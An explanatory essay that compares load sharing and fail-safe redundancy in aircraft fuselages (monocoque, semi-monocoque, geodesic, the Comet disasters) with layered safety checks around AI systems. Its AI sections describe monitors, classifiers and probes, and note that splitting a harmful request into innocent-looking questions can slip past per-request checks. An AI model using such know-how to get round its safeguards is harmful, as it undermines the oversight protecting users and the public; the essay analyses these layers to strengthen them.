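# Load sharing and fail-safe redundancy in aircraft fuselages as a model for layering safety checks around AI systems

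## What loads does a fuselage carry, and what safety checks surround an AI system?

The fuselage is the main body of an aircraft. It holds the crew, passengers and cargo, and connects the wings, tail and landing gear. Most modern fuselages consist of a thin outer sheet with a grid of stiffeners on the inside. The sheet and stiffeners each carry part of the forces of flight, an arrangement engineers call load sharing. Designers also make the structure fail-safe, meaning that if one part breaks, other parts can carry its load and the aircraft can keep flying.

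Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have a strategy that sounds similar, which they call defence in depth. They know of no single method that will always keep an AI system from doing harm, so they place several safety mechanisms in and around it and count on one to stop what another misses. Aircraft engineers have learned from decades of tests and accidents when redundancy works and when it only seems to, and some of what they know might apply to AI. Judging whether it does requires some terms from both fields.

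### The parts of a fuselage

*Fuselage Design 101* (Young, 2011), a NASA talk at a forum of the American air-accident investigators, describes the usual layout. The skin is the thin outer sheet. Stringers are light stiffeners that run lengthwise along its inner face, six to ten inches (15 to 25 cm) apart. Frames are rings, about 20 inches (50 cm) apart, that hold the cross-section in shape. Together they divide the skin into small panels. Bulkheads are walls across the fuselage that take concentrated forces, and the ones at the two ends of the cabin also seal in its air.

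The skin needs stiffeners because a thin sheet resists pulling far better than pushing. A sheet of paper is hard to tear by pulling on its ends, but pushing them together folds it at once. This sideways collapse, called buckling, can begin at stresses well below those that would break the material, according to the Embry-Riddle university textbook *Aerospace Structures*. A skin thick enough to resist buckling by itself would be heavier than a thin skin backed by stringers. The textbook treats some mild wrinkling between the stiffeners as normal because the skin springs back when the load goes away.

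### The forces on it

A force can act on a part in five ways. Tension pulls it, compression squeezes it, and torsion twists it. Shear makes one layer slide past the next, as when two plates pull in opposite directions on the rivet between them. Bending combines tension on one side of the part with compression on the other.

A fuselage in flight undergoes tension, compression, bending, shear and torsion. The wings hold it up near the middle while the weight of the nose, tail and cabin contents pulls down along its length, so it bends like a plank resting on a single support, with the top in tension and the underside in compression. The opposing lift and weight also put the sides in shear. When the pilot uses the rudder, air pushes the tail fin sideways, and because the fin stands above the fuselage, the push also twists the fuselage. Landing gear, gusts and turns add further forces.

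Cabin pressure is a different load because it comes from inside. According to Embry-Riddle, cabin pressure usually matches that of the open air at 6,000 to 8,000 feet, while the aircraft may be cruising at 36,000 feet. In the standard atmosphere, a reference table engineers use, air pressure is about 75 kilopascals at 8,000 feet and about 23 at 36,000. The difference of about 52 kilopascals pushes outward on each square metre of the cabin wall with a force equal to the weight of about five tonnes. The fuselage swells slightly on each climb and shrinks on each descent.

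The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Pressurized compartment loads* (2024), requires the structure to withstand flight loads combined with any pressure difference from zero up to the maximum setting of the relief valve. This valve lets air out when the cabin pressure climbs too high. Skin, stringers and frames each take a different part of the combined load, in proportions that depend on the type of fuselage.

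### Limit load, ultimate load and fail-safe strength

The Code of Federal Regulations defines the strength required of large aircraft in terms of two loads. Limit load is the greatest load the designer expects in service. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, which is 1.5 unless otherwise specified. The structure must bear limit load without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

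In level flight, lift equals weight. According to Young, the hardest manoeuvre for a transport aircraft requires two to three times that lift. If a design's figure is 2.5, its structure must withstand 2.5 times the level-flight load without lasting damage, and 3.75 times that load for three seconds without breaking. The extra 50% allows for approximations in the design, variation in materials and workmanship, and rare extreme gusts or emergencies.

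That reserve belongs to an undamaged aircraft. The standard for a damaged one is lower, and the official definition of fail-safe uses that lower standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) calls a structure fail-safe if it keeps its required residual strength, meaning the load it can still carry when damaged, for a period of unrepaired use after a principal element has failed or partly failed. A principal element is one that carries a significant share of the load and whose soundness matters to the whole aircraft. Examples in *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), which replaced the earlier guidance, include frames with their adjacent skin, pressure bulkheads, and door and window frames. Young puts the required strength for fail-safe structure at 80 to 100 per cent of limit load, so an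 aircraft with a broken frame may have no factor of safety left and still count as fail-safe.

Elsewhere in engineering, "fail-safe" means that a system stops safely when it fails. A railway signal is fail-safe if it turns red when its power fails, because red stops the trains. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, so its structure has to keep carrying loads with a part missing. This requires more than one load path. A load path is a chain of parts that carries a force from where it acts to where something balances it.

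The regulations give some credit for having several load paths. A manufacturer that proves strength by testing a specimen must normally correct the result for variation in the material, since the specimen may be made of better metal than other parts from the production line. The Code of Federal Regulations waives this correction where many elements contribute to the strength and the load from a failed element would move to alternate paths. One weak stringer among dozens reduces the overall strength less than a weak bolt that carries the whole load.

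Fail-safe design is one of three approaches that aircraft designers have used against gradual damage. TU Delft's lecture *Design philosophies* (2018) gives each a nickname. Under safe-life design, or "safety by retirement", the operator replaces a part before it has weakened much. Fail-safe design is "safety by design". Under damage tolerance, or "safety by inspection", a damaged structure can still carry the required loads until an inspector finds the damage. American certification rules have included damage tolerance since 1978, in addition to the older approaches.

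### Where a check can sit in an AI system

The AI systems discussed here are neural networks, which are very large collections of simple calculations governed by numbers called weights. A big model has many billions of weights. A network is called "learned" because a training program sets its weights, rather than a programmer. The program gives the network an example, compares its output with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The final weights determine how the network responds to a request, including whether it declines a dangerous one. An aircraft designer can point to a stringer on a drawing and say what it is for, but no one designed the part of a network that produces refusals.

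Developers rely on checks more than on proof partly because it is hard to prove mathematically that a neural network is safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, attribute this difficulty to the network being a highly non-linear statistical model of things as messy as human behaviour.

A safety layer is any mechanism meant to prevent or catch harmful behaviour by an AI system. Suppose a user wants a chatbot's help in making a virus more dangerous. A layer could intervene at six points.

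The earliest check is on the training data. Developers can remove specialist texts on the subject before training begins, so that the network has less to learn from.

The next check is the trained refusal. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the network's answers, a second model is trained to predict their judgements, and further training adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the judges consistently prefer a refusal to a recipe, the network becomes more likely to refuse. In a variant, another AI system judges the answers using a written set of principles.

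A third check monitors the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between request and answer. It uses a probe, a small classifier trained on examples to detect patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany harmful requests. The probe can raise an alarm before the answer is complete, and it may detect something that the wording of the request conceals.

Input and output classifiers are programs that run outside the network. One checks the request before it reaches the chatbot, another checks the answer before it reaches the user, and either can block what it checks.

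Usage monitoring covers many conversations. A user who splits the virus project into twenty innocent-looking questions may get past every check applied to one question at a time, and the pattern may show only in the account's full record.

Human review comes last. Reviewers are few and work slowly, so they read only the cases that the automatic layers have flagged. They can close an account or overrule a false alarm.

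According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers combine safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring after deployment. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the news site Help Net Security, also lists provenance tags and watermarks, hidden marks that help investigators trace AI-made material after an incident.

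Each of these layers has a miss rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. Making a classifier stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate. False alarms can be the bigger burden because nearly all use is harmless. With a false-alarm rate of one per cent, reviewers would receive 10,000 of every million harmless requests. A developer therefore cannot just make one layer strict enough to catch everything, which is a major reason to have several.

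### The Swiss cheese picture and the question it leaves open

According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes defence in depth as using several safeguards at once, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. The report illustrates this with the Swiss cheese model, which Reason (2000) used in *Human error* to explain accidents in complex organisations. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions under which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

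Dung and Mai use numbers to show the appeal of stacking slices. A single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten are much weaker individually. But if their failures are independent, so that one failing does not make the others more or less likely to fail, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten always fail on the same occasions, the risk is 0.1, ten times that of the single better technique. The benefit of the extra layers therefore depends entirely on how far their failures coincide, which cannot be worked out from the number of layers. Evidence from real use does not yet settle this either. According to Hogan Lovells, the 2026 report finds that current measures do not reliably prevent harm and that evidence of how well they work in real-world conditions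 remains limited.

The fuselage may offer at least two lessons beyond "use several layers". First, its parts carry their load at the same time, so when one breaks, its neighbours must carry more. Redundancy therefore depends on spare strength in the right places as well as on the number of parts. The Swiss cheese model of safety does not capture this, because a hole in one slice leaves the others unchanged. Second, aircraft engineers have an agreed load that the damaged structure must still carry. For AI systems, Help Net Security reports that the people responsible for security have to judge their exposure without dependable benchmarks.

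Neither point helps an AI developer unless the comparison holds. A chatbot's filters may not take up any load when another filter fails, in which case the lesson about spare strength would not apply. Attackers can also search for a request that gets past every layer, whereas gusts of wind are not aimed at a fuselage's weakest panel. The comparison is useful only if it yields a rule about where to put safety layers, how strong to make them or how to inspect them, and that rule holds up in experiments on actual AI systems.

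Nobody appears to have worked out this comparison before, though writers on AI safety do borrow from aviation. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) uses aircraft to explain how safety requirements set acceptable failure rates and demand defence in depth. But its example of a hazard is an aircraft pitching nose-down without a command, and it discusses how to write requirements rather than how skin and stringers share a load. Dung and Mai use nuclear power stations as their illustration. The fuselage model is an analogy built from two separate literatures, one on aircraft structures and one on AI safety, and is still a hypothesis.

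## How do the three types of fuselage share external loads and cabin pressure?

Engineers sort fuselages into three types by how much of the load the outer surface carries. In a monocoque, the skin carries nearly all of it. In a semi-monocoque, the usual type for modern airliners, stringers and frames share the load with the skin. In a geodesic fuselage, a lattice of crossing members carries the load, and the fabric cover adds very little strength. All three types can withstand bending and twisting. Cabin pressure is harder to contain, and engineers never found a good way to do it with a geodesic fuselage.

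### Stiffness sets the shares

If two metal straps lie side by side between a pair of clamps and someone pulls the clamps apart, both straps stretch by the same amount. The stiffer strap resists with more force, so it carries more of the load. Collier Aerospace's *Buckling Crippling* (2023), a set of slides for structural engineers, makes the same point by comparing such parts to parallel springs.

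For straight parts of equal length, the share of each one is

Pᵢ = P × EᵢAᵢ / Σ EⱼAⱼ

Here P is the total force, Pᵢ is the force in one part, and A is a part's cross-sectional area. E is the part's Young's modulus, which measures how hard its material is to stretch. It equals the stress (force per unit of area) divided by the strain (the fraction by which the part lengthens). Σ means that EA is summed over all the parts. The rule holds because every part has the same strain. The force in each part is EA times the strain, so the forces are proportional to EA.

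Steel has an elastic modulus of about 200,000 megapascals and aluminium about 72,000. If a steel strap and an aluminium strap of equal area share a pull of 10,000 newtons, the steel takes about 7,350 and the aluminium 2,650.

In the formula, a part's share of the load depends on its stiffness and not on its strength, so a stiff but weak part will break first and leave its load to the rest. Young lists the usual fuselage metals as one aluminium alloy for the skin, because it resists cracking, and a stronger one for frames and stringers. The two alloys have almost the same modulus, so the stronger one gives the frames and stringers a larger reserve of strength but not a larger share of the load. That share depends on how much metal the designer puts there.

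The formula also gives a rough estimate of how the load shifts when a part breaks. If two equal members share a load and one fails, the load on the other doubles. If one of twenty fails, the other nineteen each carry about 5 per cent more. In a real fuselage, that 5 per cent is too low for the members nearest the break, because the load has to pass through the skin and most of it goes to them.

For the shares to stay fixed, every part must also keep its stiffness, and a thin sheet loses much of its stiffness when it buckles.

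### Monocoque: the skin carries nearly everything

In a true monocoque, frames and bulkheads shape the body and take concentrated loads, but there are no lengthwise stiffeners. According to *Analysis And Design Of Composite And Metallic Flight Vehicle Structures* (Abbott, 2019), the skin must therefore carry the primary stresses and keep the fuselage rigid, and the biggest problem is making it strong enough without making it too heavy. The Deperdussin racing aeroplane of 1912 solved this with a shell of three glued layers of poplar veneer. A metal wall is much thinner than a wooden one of the same weight, and few metal aircraft have been pure monocoques.

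The formula for buckling shows how severe the problem is. For a flat panel with support along all four edges, buckling starts at a stress of about

3.6 × E × (t/b)²

where t is the thickness of the panel and b its width, as LibreTexts' *Ultimate Strength of Plates*, a chapter from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets out. Because the ratio is squared, doubling the width cuts the buckling stress to a quarter.

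A flat aluminium panel 0.036 inches (0.9 mm) thick and 8 inches wide, a typical distance between stringers, starts to buckle at about 760 pounds per square inch (psi). The metal does not deform permanently until about 46,000 psi, so the panel buckles at less than 2 per cent of the stress the metal could bear. Without the stringers, the panel would be wider and would buckle at an even lower stress. Real fuselage panels are curved, which helps them resist buckling, but the gap is very large. To close it by thickness alone, a flat 8-inch panel would have to be 0.28 inches thick and would weigh almost eight times as much.

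Closing the gap with stiffeners alone is no easier. In *Structures of Thin Sheet Metal, Their Design and Construction* (1928), the German engineer Herbert Wagner described an early attempt, an iron monoplane that Hugo Junkers had built in 1915 with many stiffeners welded to a smooth skin. Using the full strength of the steel required stiffeners no more than sixty sheet thicknesses apart, or 15 millimetres for this very thin sheet. The light aluminium alloy duralumin needed even closer spacing, and builders could not weld it. Junkers gave up the method and turned to corrugated sheet.

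Dents also weaken a monocoque. A thin wall can bear a lot of compression while it keeps its intended shape, because the force runs along the wall. At a dent, the wall lies to one side of the line of force, so the force bends it and deepens the dent. An empty drinks can, for example, will hold a considerable weight until someone presses in its side. A monocoque has no stringer next to the dent to take over the load, so the load has to pass through the neighbouring skin, which is as thin as the part that gave way.

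### Semi-monocoque: a division of labour

A fuselage under bending works much like an I-beam, a girder with thick strips called flanges along the top and bottom and a thin upright wall called a web between them. The flanges take the bending, one in tension and the other in compression, and the web takes the shear. In a semi-monocoque, the stringers along the top and bottom serve as flanges, and the skin on the two sides serves as the web.

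A deeper fuselage needs less force in its top and bottom to resist the same bending. The force in each flange is roughly the bending moment (the load times its distance) divided by the depth of the beam. In a fuselage 3.76 metres deep, a ten-tonne load ten metres behind the wing puts about 27 tonnes of tension along the top and 27 tonnes of compression along the bottom. Halving the depth would double both figures. Metal therefore resists bending best near the outer surface, where the skin and stringers are.

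According to Young, the stringers carry the lengthwise tension and compression, and the skin carries the shear and cabin pressure. Frames hold the fuselage's shape and spread loads into the skin. AeroToolbox's *Aircraft Fuselage Structural Design and Layout* adds that large frames are necessary where the wings and tail join the body, because these transfer their forces to it at a few points.

A sideways gust on the tail fin shows how these parts form a load path. The fin's fittings push on a heavy frame, which spreads the force around its ring and into the skin. The skin carries it forward as shear, panel by panel. Each panel also pulls or pushes a little on the stringers along its edges, so the tension on one side of the fuselage and the compression on the other build up steadily towards the wing. At the wing, other heavy frames take the force out of the skin.

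Abbott notes that no single component of a semi-monocoque could carry the loads of flight and landing. If all the stringers were lost, the skin could not replace them. The redundancy comes from having dozens of stringers and hundreds of panels, so that a lost one has neighbours of the same kind. A design can share a load among different parts without being able to lose any one of them.

The sources differ somewhat on how much load the stringers carry. Young says they carry the bending. Abbott says they mainly give the fuselage its shape and hold the skin, while more of the bending is carried by longerons, which are heavier and fewer lengthwise members. Both arrangements exist, and manufacturers do not use the names consistently. The difference matters for redundancy because losing one of four longerons weakens the fuselage much more than losing one of sixty stringers.

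### How a buckled skin goes on working

AeroToolbox says that buckling reduces the skin's ability to carry shear, and that designers space the stringers and frames to prevent it. Alternatively, according to Abbott, designers can let the skin of an aluminium semi-monocoque buckle above normal service loads, which generally gives the lightest structure. They can do this because a buckled panel loses stiffness but keeps some of its strength. Abbott says they rarely allow it in carbon-fibre structures. A buckled panel behaves differently under compression than under shear.

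Under compression, a thin panel between two stringers at first shortens evenly across its width, but then its middle bulges. The middle can now shorten by bowing further, which takes little force, while the strips beside the stringers stay straight and stiff. Since stiffer parts carry more load, it shifts to the edges. According to LibreTexts, the panel can still take more load, but with half its earlier stiffness.

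Theodore von Kármán found a simple way to calculate the result in 1932. He treated the middle of the panel as carrying nothing and the two edge strips as carrying everything, right up to the yield stress, at which the metal starts to deform permanently. To find how wide the strips are, he turned the buckling formula round and asked what width of panel would buckle at exactly the yield stress. The answer is the effective width:

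w = 1.9 × t × √(E/Y)

where Y is the yield stress. LibreTexts works this out for a steel with a yield stress of 320 megapascals and gets 47.5 times the thickness. For an aluminium alloy with the same yield stress it comes to 28.5 times the thickness.

In the 8-inch aluminium panel above, the effective width is about one inch, half an inch beside each stringer. The other seven inches contribute nothing at collapse, yet the panel is then carrying nearly eight times the load at which it first buckled.

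Experimenters have since checked the formula against many tests. LibreTexts reports that the original version needs a small correction because it overestimates the strength of fairly stocky plates by about 15 per cent, though the error is slight for slender plates like aircraft skin. Lundquist, in *Comparison of Three Methods for Calculating the Compressive Strength*, tested the idea on a sheet with stiffeners attached, as in a fuselage. Of the three methods, the one that treated each stiffener and an effective width of sheet as a single column agreed best with the measurements. The boundary between skin and stringer therefore depends partly on load, since at high compression a strip of the skin in effect becomes part of the stringer.

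Shear produces a different pattern. *A Summary of Diagonal Tension* (Kuhn, Peterson and Levin, 1952) explains it with a frame of four stiff bars, hinged at the corners and braced by two slender diagonals. A push that would skew the frame loads both diagonals equally at first, one in tension and the other in compression. At a certain load the compressed diagonal buckles and can take hardly any more, so the diagonal in tension supplies nearly all of the additional bracing force.

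A thin sheet in the same frame acts as if it contained countless diagonals in both directions. When it buckles, slanting folds appear, and the sheet carries tension along them. This tension pulls the top and bottom of the frame together, so the stiffeners at the sheet's edges have to act as posts. The panel now works as a truss, like those in railway bridges. Wagner worked this out at the Rohrbach aircraft company, outlined it in 1928 and published the full theory in 1929. Until then, designers had normally treated such a sheet, called a web, as having failed once it buckled.

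For a beam whose web is a buckled sheet of this kind, Kuhn and colleagues give the tension in the sheet as

σ = 2S / (h × t × sin 2α)

S is the shear force, h the depth of the beam, t the thickness of the sheet and α the angle of the folds, usually about 40 degrees. At 45 degrees the tension is twice the shear stress the sheet would have had if it had not buckled. The compression in each upright stiffener is S × (d/h) × tan α, where d is the distance between stiffeners.

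Suppose a shear force of 1,000 pounds acts on a beam 10 inches deep, with a web 0.036 inches thick and uprights every 5 inches. Before the web buckles, its shear stress is about 2,800 psi and the force puts no direct load on the uprights. Once the web has buckled into fully developed folds at 40 degrees, the tension in the sheet is about 5,600 psi and each upright carries 420 pounds of compression. Each flange gains about 600 pounds as well. The buckled web can keep carrying the shear only if the designer has made the uprights and flanges strong enough for these added loads.

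Wagner tested a model girder by hanging bags of shot from it. Slight pressure from a hand started the folds, which vanished when the load was removed. After folding began, the load could grow "100 to 500-fold" without the girder failing. That range applies to extremely thin webs, whose buckling load is close to zero, so almost any useful strength is a large multiple of it. Kuhn and colleagues say only that the final load can be many times the buckling load. They treat Wagner's pure case as a limit that real webs approach but never reach, because a real sheet keeps some of its resistance to compression. Their method interpolates between an unbuckled web and a fully buckled one, and they describe it as a mixture of simple theory and empirical results. Seventy years later, Collier Aerospace similarly says that hand calculations of buckled structure rely on formulas fitted to large amounts of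 test data.

Unexpectedly, the folds also help the uprights resist buckling. When an upright starts to bow out of line, it kinks the tight folds crossing it, and they pull it back. Wagner calculated that this raises the uprights' buckling load to between four and seven times that of free-standing ones.

Wagner also described how some builders spoiled this arrangement by laying flat sheets over a complete framework and adding a few widely spaced stiffeners. The stiffeners were too far apart to stop the sheet from buckling. They also crossed the folds at an angle, where they gave way under the pull and kept the tension from developing. Wagner called them "superfluous weight" and advised builders either to put them close together or to leave them out. An extra part can therefore weaken a structure by interrupting a load path, and adding another safety layer to an AI system may carry a similar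 risk.

### Geodesic: the crossing members of the Wellington

A geodesic is the shortest line between two points on a curved surface, like the route of a long-distance flight on a globe. The British engineer Barnes Wallis used geodesics in the wiring around the gasbags of the airship R.100, then moved to aeroplanes at the manufacturer Vickers in 1930. According to the Barnes Wallis Foundation's *Geodetic Aircraft Design*, he found that their fuselages had a rectangular skeleton inside a wooden framework that served only to give the fabric a streamlined shape. Wallis removed the framework and moved the skeleton out to the surface, where its members followed the curve of the body in two sets of spirals, one winding left and the other right. This left the inside clear for bombs and fuel.

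When the fuselage twists, one of the two sets goes into tension and the other into compression. A curved member tends to straighten and press inwards under tension, and to bow outwards under compression. The two sets are joined where they cross, so each holds the other in place. This repeats the frame with two diagonals hundreds of times over the surface, but here the compressed diagonal does not buckle because it has a support every few inches.

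Spirals alone resist a lengthwise pull poorly because the diamonds between them can stretch like a garden trellis, so Wallis's drawings include longerons. The fabric lay over the lattice on wooden battens and provided a smooth surface for airflow.

Vickers used the method for the Wellesley bomber and then for the Wellington, which first flew in 1936. BAE Systems' *Vickers Wellington* reports that 11,461 Wellingtons were built, more than any other British bomber of the Second World War.

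The Wellington is famous for surviving battle damage. BAE Systems says that its robust construction saved aircraft and lives on night operations, and the Government of Canada's *Vickers Wellington* says that it often came through damage that would have destroyed other types. Both statements are general and give no figures. Supporting them would require knowing how many Wellingtons were hit, where they were hit, and how many of those came home, along with the same numbers for a stressed-skin bomber on similar raids. A damaged aircraft that returned to base proves only that one frame survived one pattern of damage. Any design will look tough if it is judged by its survivors alone, because the aircraft that broke up over Germany are missing from the evidence.

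The claim has a plausible mechanism. A shell that passes through the fabric makes a hole in a covering that carried almost no load. If it cuts a member of the lattice, the members on either side can carry the force around the gap. It is reasonable to believe that the Wellington tolerated damage well, but we can't tell from this evidence how much better it was than its contemporaries.

Wallis also said that his method gave a "much lighter, stiffer and stronger structure than ever before". He was comparing it with the skeleton-and-fairing aeroplanes of about 1930, and its advantage over metal stressed-skin designs is doubtful. *Vickers Wellington question*, a discussion on a forum about Second World War aircraft, cites the historian Francis K. Mason on the Windsor, a later four-engined geodesic bomber. The Windsor needed a main wheel under each engine because of its long span and the weight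 far out on the wing. The Avro Lincoln, a heavier stressed-skin bomber with a relatively more slender wing, had only two main wheels. This comparison is second-hand and a crude test of structural efficiency, but it counts against an advantage over stressed-skin designs.

According to the same discussion, the Windsor's fabric cover tended to balloon at high speed. Vickers replaced it with a heavy, wire-backed fabric, which slowed the aircraft by 25 miles per hour. Geodesic fuselages were also awkward to produce, because a factory had to assemble each one whole, whereas it could build a stressed-skin fuselage in sections. The Viking, an airliner that Vickers developed from the Wellington after the war, had geodesic wings and a metal stressed-skin fuselage. Later Vikings had stressed skin throughout, and Vickers did not return to geodesic construction. By then passenger aircraft were starting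 to fly high enough to need pressurized cabins.

### What cabin pressure does to a cylinder

Young finds the stress that cabin pressure causes in a fuselage wall by balancing the forces at each of two imaginary cuts through the fuselage. Let p be the pressure difference, r the fuselage radius and t the skin thickness.

Cut a short length of the cylinder, dx, into an upper and a lower half. The pressure pushes the halves apart with a force of p × 2r × dx. Only the skin along the two cut edges holds them together, and its area is 2 × t × dx. Dividing the force by the area gives the hoop stress, which runs around the circumference:

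hoop stress = pr/t

Now cut straight across the cylinder. The pressure pushes the end away with a force of p × πr². The skin holds it with a ring of metal whose area is 2πr × t. This gives the lengthwise stress:

lengthwise stress = pr/2t

The hoop stress is twice the lengthwise stress, which is why a sausage in a hot pan splits along its length.

A radius of 74 inches and a skin thickness of 0.036 inches are realistic for a single-aisle airliner. At 36,000 feet, the pressure in the cabin is about 7.5 psi (52 kilopascals) higher than outside. With these values, the hoop stress is about 15,400 psi and the lengthwise stress about 7,700 psi. The pressure pushes outward on each end of the cabin with a force of 129,000 pounds, or almost 60 tonnes.

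That result is for a bare monocoque shell, and Young also estimates how stiffeners change it. If the stringers have the same total cross-section as the skin, the lengthwise stress falls by half, to about 0.25 pr/t, or from 7,700 to about 3,900 psi in the example. If the frames have as much metal as the skin, the hoop stress falls only to about 0.8 pr/t, or from 15,400 to about 12,300 psi.

Doubling the metal halves the average stress, which gives the figure of 0.25 pr/t for stringers, but the skin carries more than half of the force. Mississippi State University's *Special Problems in Pressurized Cabin Stress Analysis* points out that a stringer and the skin attached to it have the same strain but different stresses, because the skin is under stress in two directions and the stringer in only one. Aluminium that stretches in one direction shrinks in the direction across it by about a third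 as much, so the strong hoop tension tends to shorten the skin lengthwise, which reduces the stress in the stringers. Including this effect in the balance of forces gives about 0.42 pr/t in the skin and 0.08 pr/t in the stringers. The skin therefore carries five times as much of the lengthwise pressure load as stringers of equal area, whereas the basic stiffness formula, which assumes stress in one direction only, would have predicted equal shares.

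Frames share the pressure load less effectively than stringers because of where they sit. The lengthwise force enters at the ends of the cabin, and over many feet of fuselage it can spread among skin and stringers until they stretch together. Pressure, however, acts on the skin everywhere at once. For a frame to relieve the hoop stress, load has to travel sideways to it through the skin. Frames are about 20 inches apart, so the skin midway between them is about 10 inches from the nearest one. A thin sheet bends too easily to transfer much load over that distance, so it bulges slightly between the frames and carries the hoop tension by itself. Some frames also touch the skin only through the stringers, an arrangement Young calls "floating", which lets the skin expand a little before the frame resists.

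Using the same metal to double the thickness of the skin would reduce the hoop stress to 0.5 pr/t. Frames are an inefficient way to resist pressure, and airliners have them mainly to keep the body round and to stop long stringers from buckling. In practice, the skin carries most of the hoop tension, with only modest help. A lengthwise tear cuts across this load path, so designers also need a way to stop cracks.

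Cabin pressure and bending both load the fuselage lengthwise. Pressure adds to the tension from bending along the top of the fuselage. Along the underside, it offsets some of the compression and makes buckling less likely. Designers can't rely on this effect, because an aircraft may meet a violent gust soon after take-off or after losing its cabin air.

### How Vickers pressurised a fabric-covered bomber

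A cloth cover over an open lattice cannot hold air, and the lattice has no continuous hoop of metal to resist the tension from cabin pressure. When the British authorities asked for a bomber that could operate at 35,000 feet, Vickers had to put a separate pressure vessel inside the Wellington. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Mark V had a cylindrical pressure chamber, a small pressurised dome for the pilot's head, and a ceiling of 36,800 feet. The chamber swelled and shrank with the pressure independently of the airframe, so Vickers attached it only at the points where lattice members met.

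The parts of this arrangement shared almost no load. The cabin bore the pressure, the lattice bore the flight loads, and the fabric kept the wind out, so each had to be strong enough to do its job on its own. In an airliner, the same sheet of aluminium holds the air in, carries the shear and forms the outer surface. This saves weight, but it means that one tear affects all three functions.

Wallis's patent *Pressure-tight cabin for aircraft* (Google Patents), which he filed in Britain in 1941, proposes an airtight inner wall laid against the inside of the lattice. The wall is a cloth woven from strong steel wire and textile thread, with the wires running around the body to take the hoop stress. A coat of rubber latex makes it airtight, and a lining of cellular rubber closes bullet holes. Wallis argued that a pressurised metal skin would be hard to make from thin sheet, and that a crew could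 not repair a bullet's jagged exit hole during flight. The patent is not evidence that any Wellington flew with such a wall.

The Mark VI was the high-altitude version that went into limited production, and Vickers built 64 of them between May 1942 and January 1943. On 12 July 1942, one of the test aircraft, W5795, dived from high altitude and broke up in the air, killing the crew. Weapons and Warfare gives the probable cause as a propeller blade that broke off, went through the pressure cabin and hit the pilot. If that is right, the lattice's many load paths did not help, because the aircraft depended on a single pilot.

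### The three types compared

The pressure figures below are Young's. Those for the semi-monocoque assume that the stringers, or the frames, contain as much metal as the skin.

| | Monocoque | Semi-monocoque | Geodesic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending | Skin | Stringers, with the strips of skin beside them | Lattice and longerons |
| Shear and twisting | Skin | Skin; once it buckles, diagonal folds carry tension while stringers and frames act as posts | Crossing members, one set in tension and the other in compression |
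| Hoop tension from cabin pressure | Skin, at pr/t | Mostly skin, at about 0.8 pr/t | Separate pressure cabin |
| Lengthwise tension from cabin pressure | Skin, at pr/2t | Skin and stringers, at about 0.25 pr/t on average | Separate pressure cabin |
| Effect of losing one member | A cut or dent weakens the only main load path, and the force crowds into the skin around it | A broken stringer leaves its load to nearby stringers and skin; a torn panel loses shear strength and cabin air | A cut member leaves its load to those around the gap, and the members that crossed it lose a support; torn fabric costs little strength |

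## How does a fuselage stay in one piece when a part breaks?

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner with a pressurised cabin, entered service on 2 May 1952. On 10 January 1954, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba while climbing through 27,000 feet, killing all 35 people on board. De Havilland modified the rest of the fleet to guard against every cause its engineers could imagine, including fatigue in the wings but not in the fuselage. Fatigue is the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, each too small to break it. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing another 21 people.

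The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes how investigators found the cause. They put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water, then repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin until the pressure matched that of a flight and let it out. Water barely compresses, so a rupture would release much less energy than it would with compressed air, leaving the fuselage fit to examine. The fuselage had already made 1,230 flights, and after 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, it split at the corner of a squarish escape-hatch window. Searchers then recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof with fatigue damage beside another squarish window. Hoop tension has to pass around a window, and it concentrates at sharp corners.

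The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights, although de Havilland expected a Comet to last for 10,000. Its evidence was a test fuselage that had survived 16,000 pressure cycles, but the company had earlier pressurized that fuselage about 30 times, to as much as twice the working pressure. According to the FAA, the overload permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had gone through this, so the test was little help in predicting how long those aircraft would last.

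*Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) puts more weight on manufacturing flaws. The Elba aircraft left the factory with a crack at the edge of a window opening. Workers had drilled a hole at the end of the crack to stop it, which was accepted practice. The skin alloy had little resistance to cracking, so small flaws caused large differences in fuselage life. Both explanations are probably right, but the overload cannot explain why the Comet in the tank lasted more than twice as many flights as the one lost off Elba, since neither had been taken to double pressure.

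Better window corners would have delayed the cracks, but nothing in the Comet's skin could stop a crack once it was long enough to spread rapidly. Tiffany and colleagues note that the aircraft had no reinforcing straps and no frames fixed directly to the skin. Boeing and Douglas, then developing their first jet airliners, both set out to build fuselages that could survive a long crack.

### Safe-life and fail-safe design

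The Comet was a safe-life design, so its safety depended on a good estimate of how long it would last. Under the FAA's 1986 guidance, engineers estimate that life from tests and then shorten it by a "scatter factor" to allow for variation between aircraft. Fail-safe structure gives some protection if the estimate is wrong.

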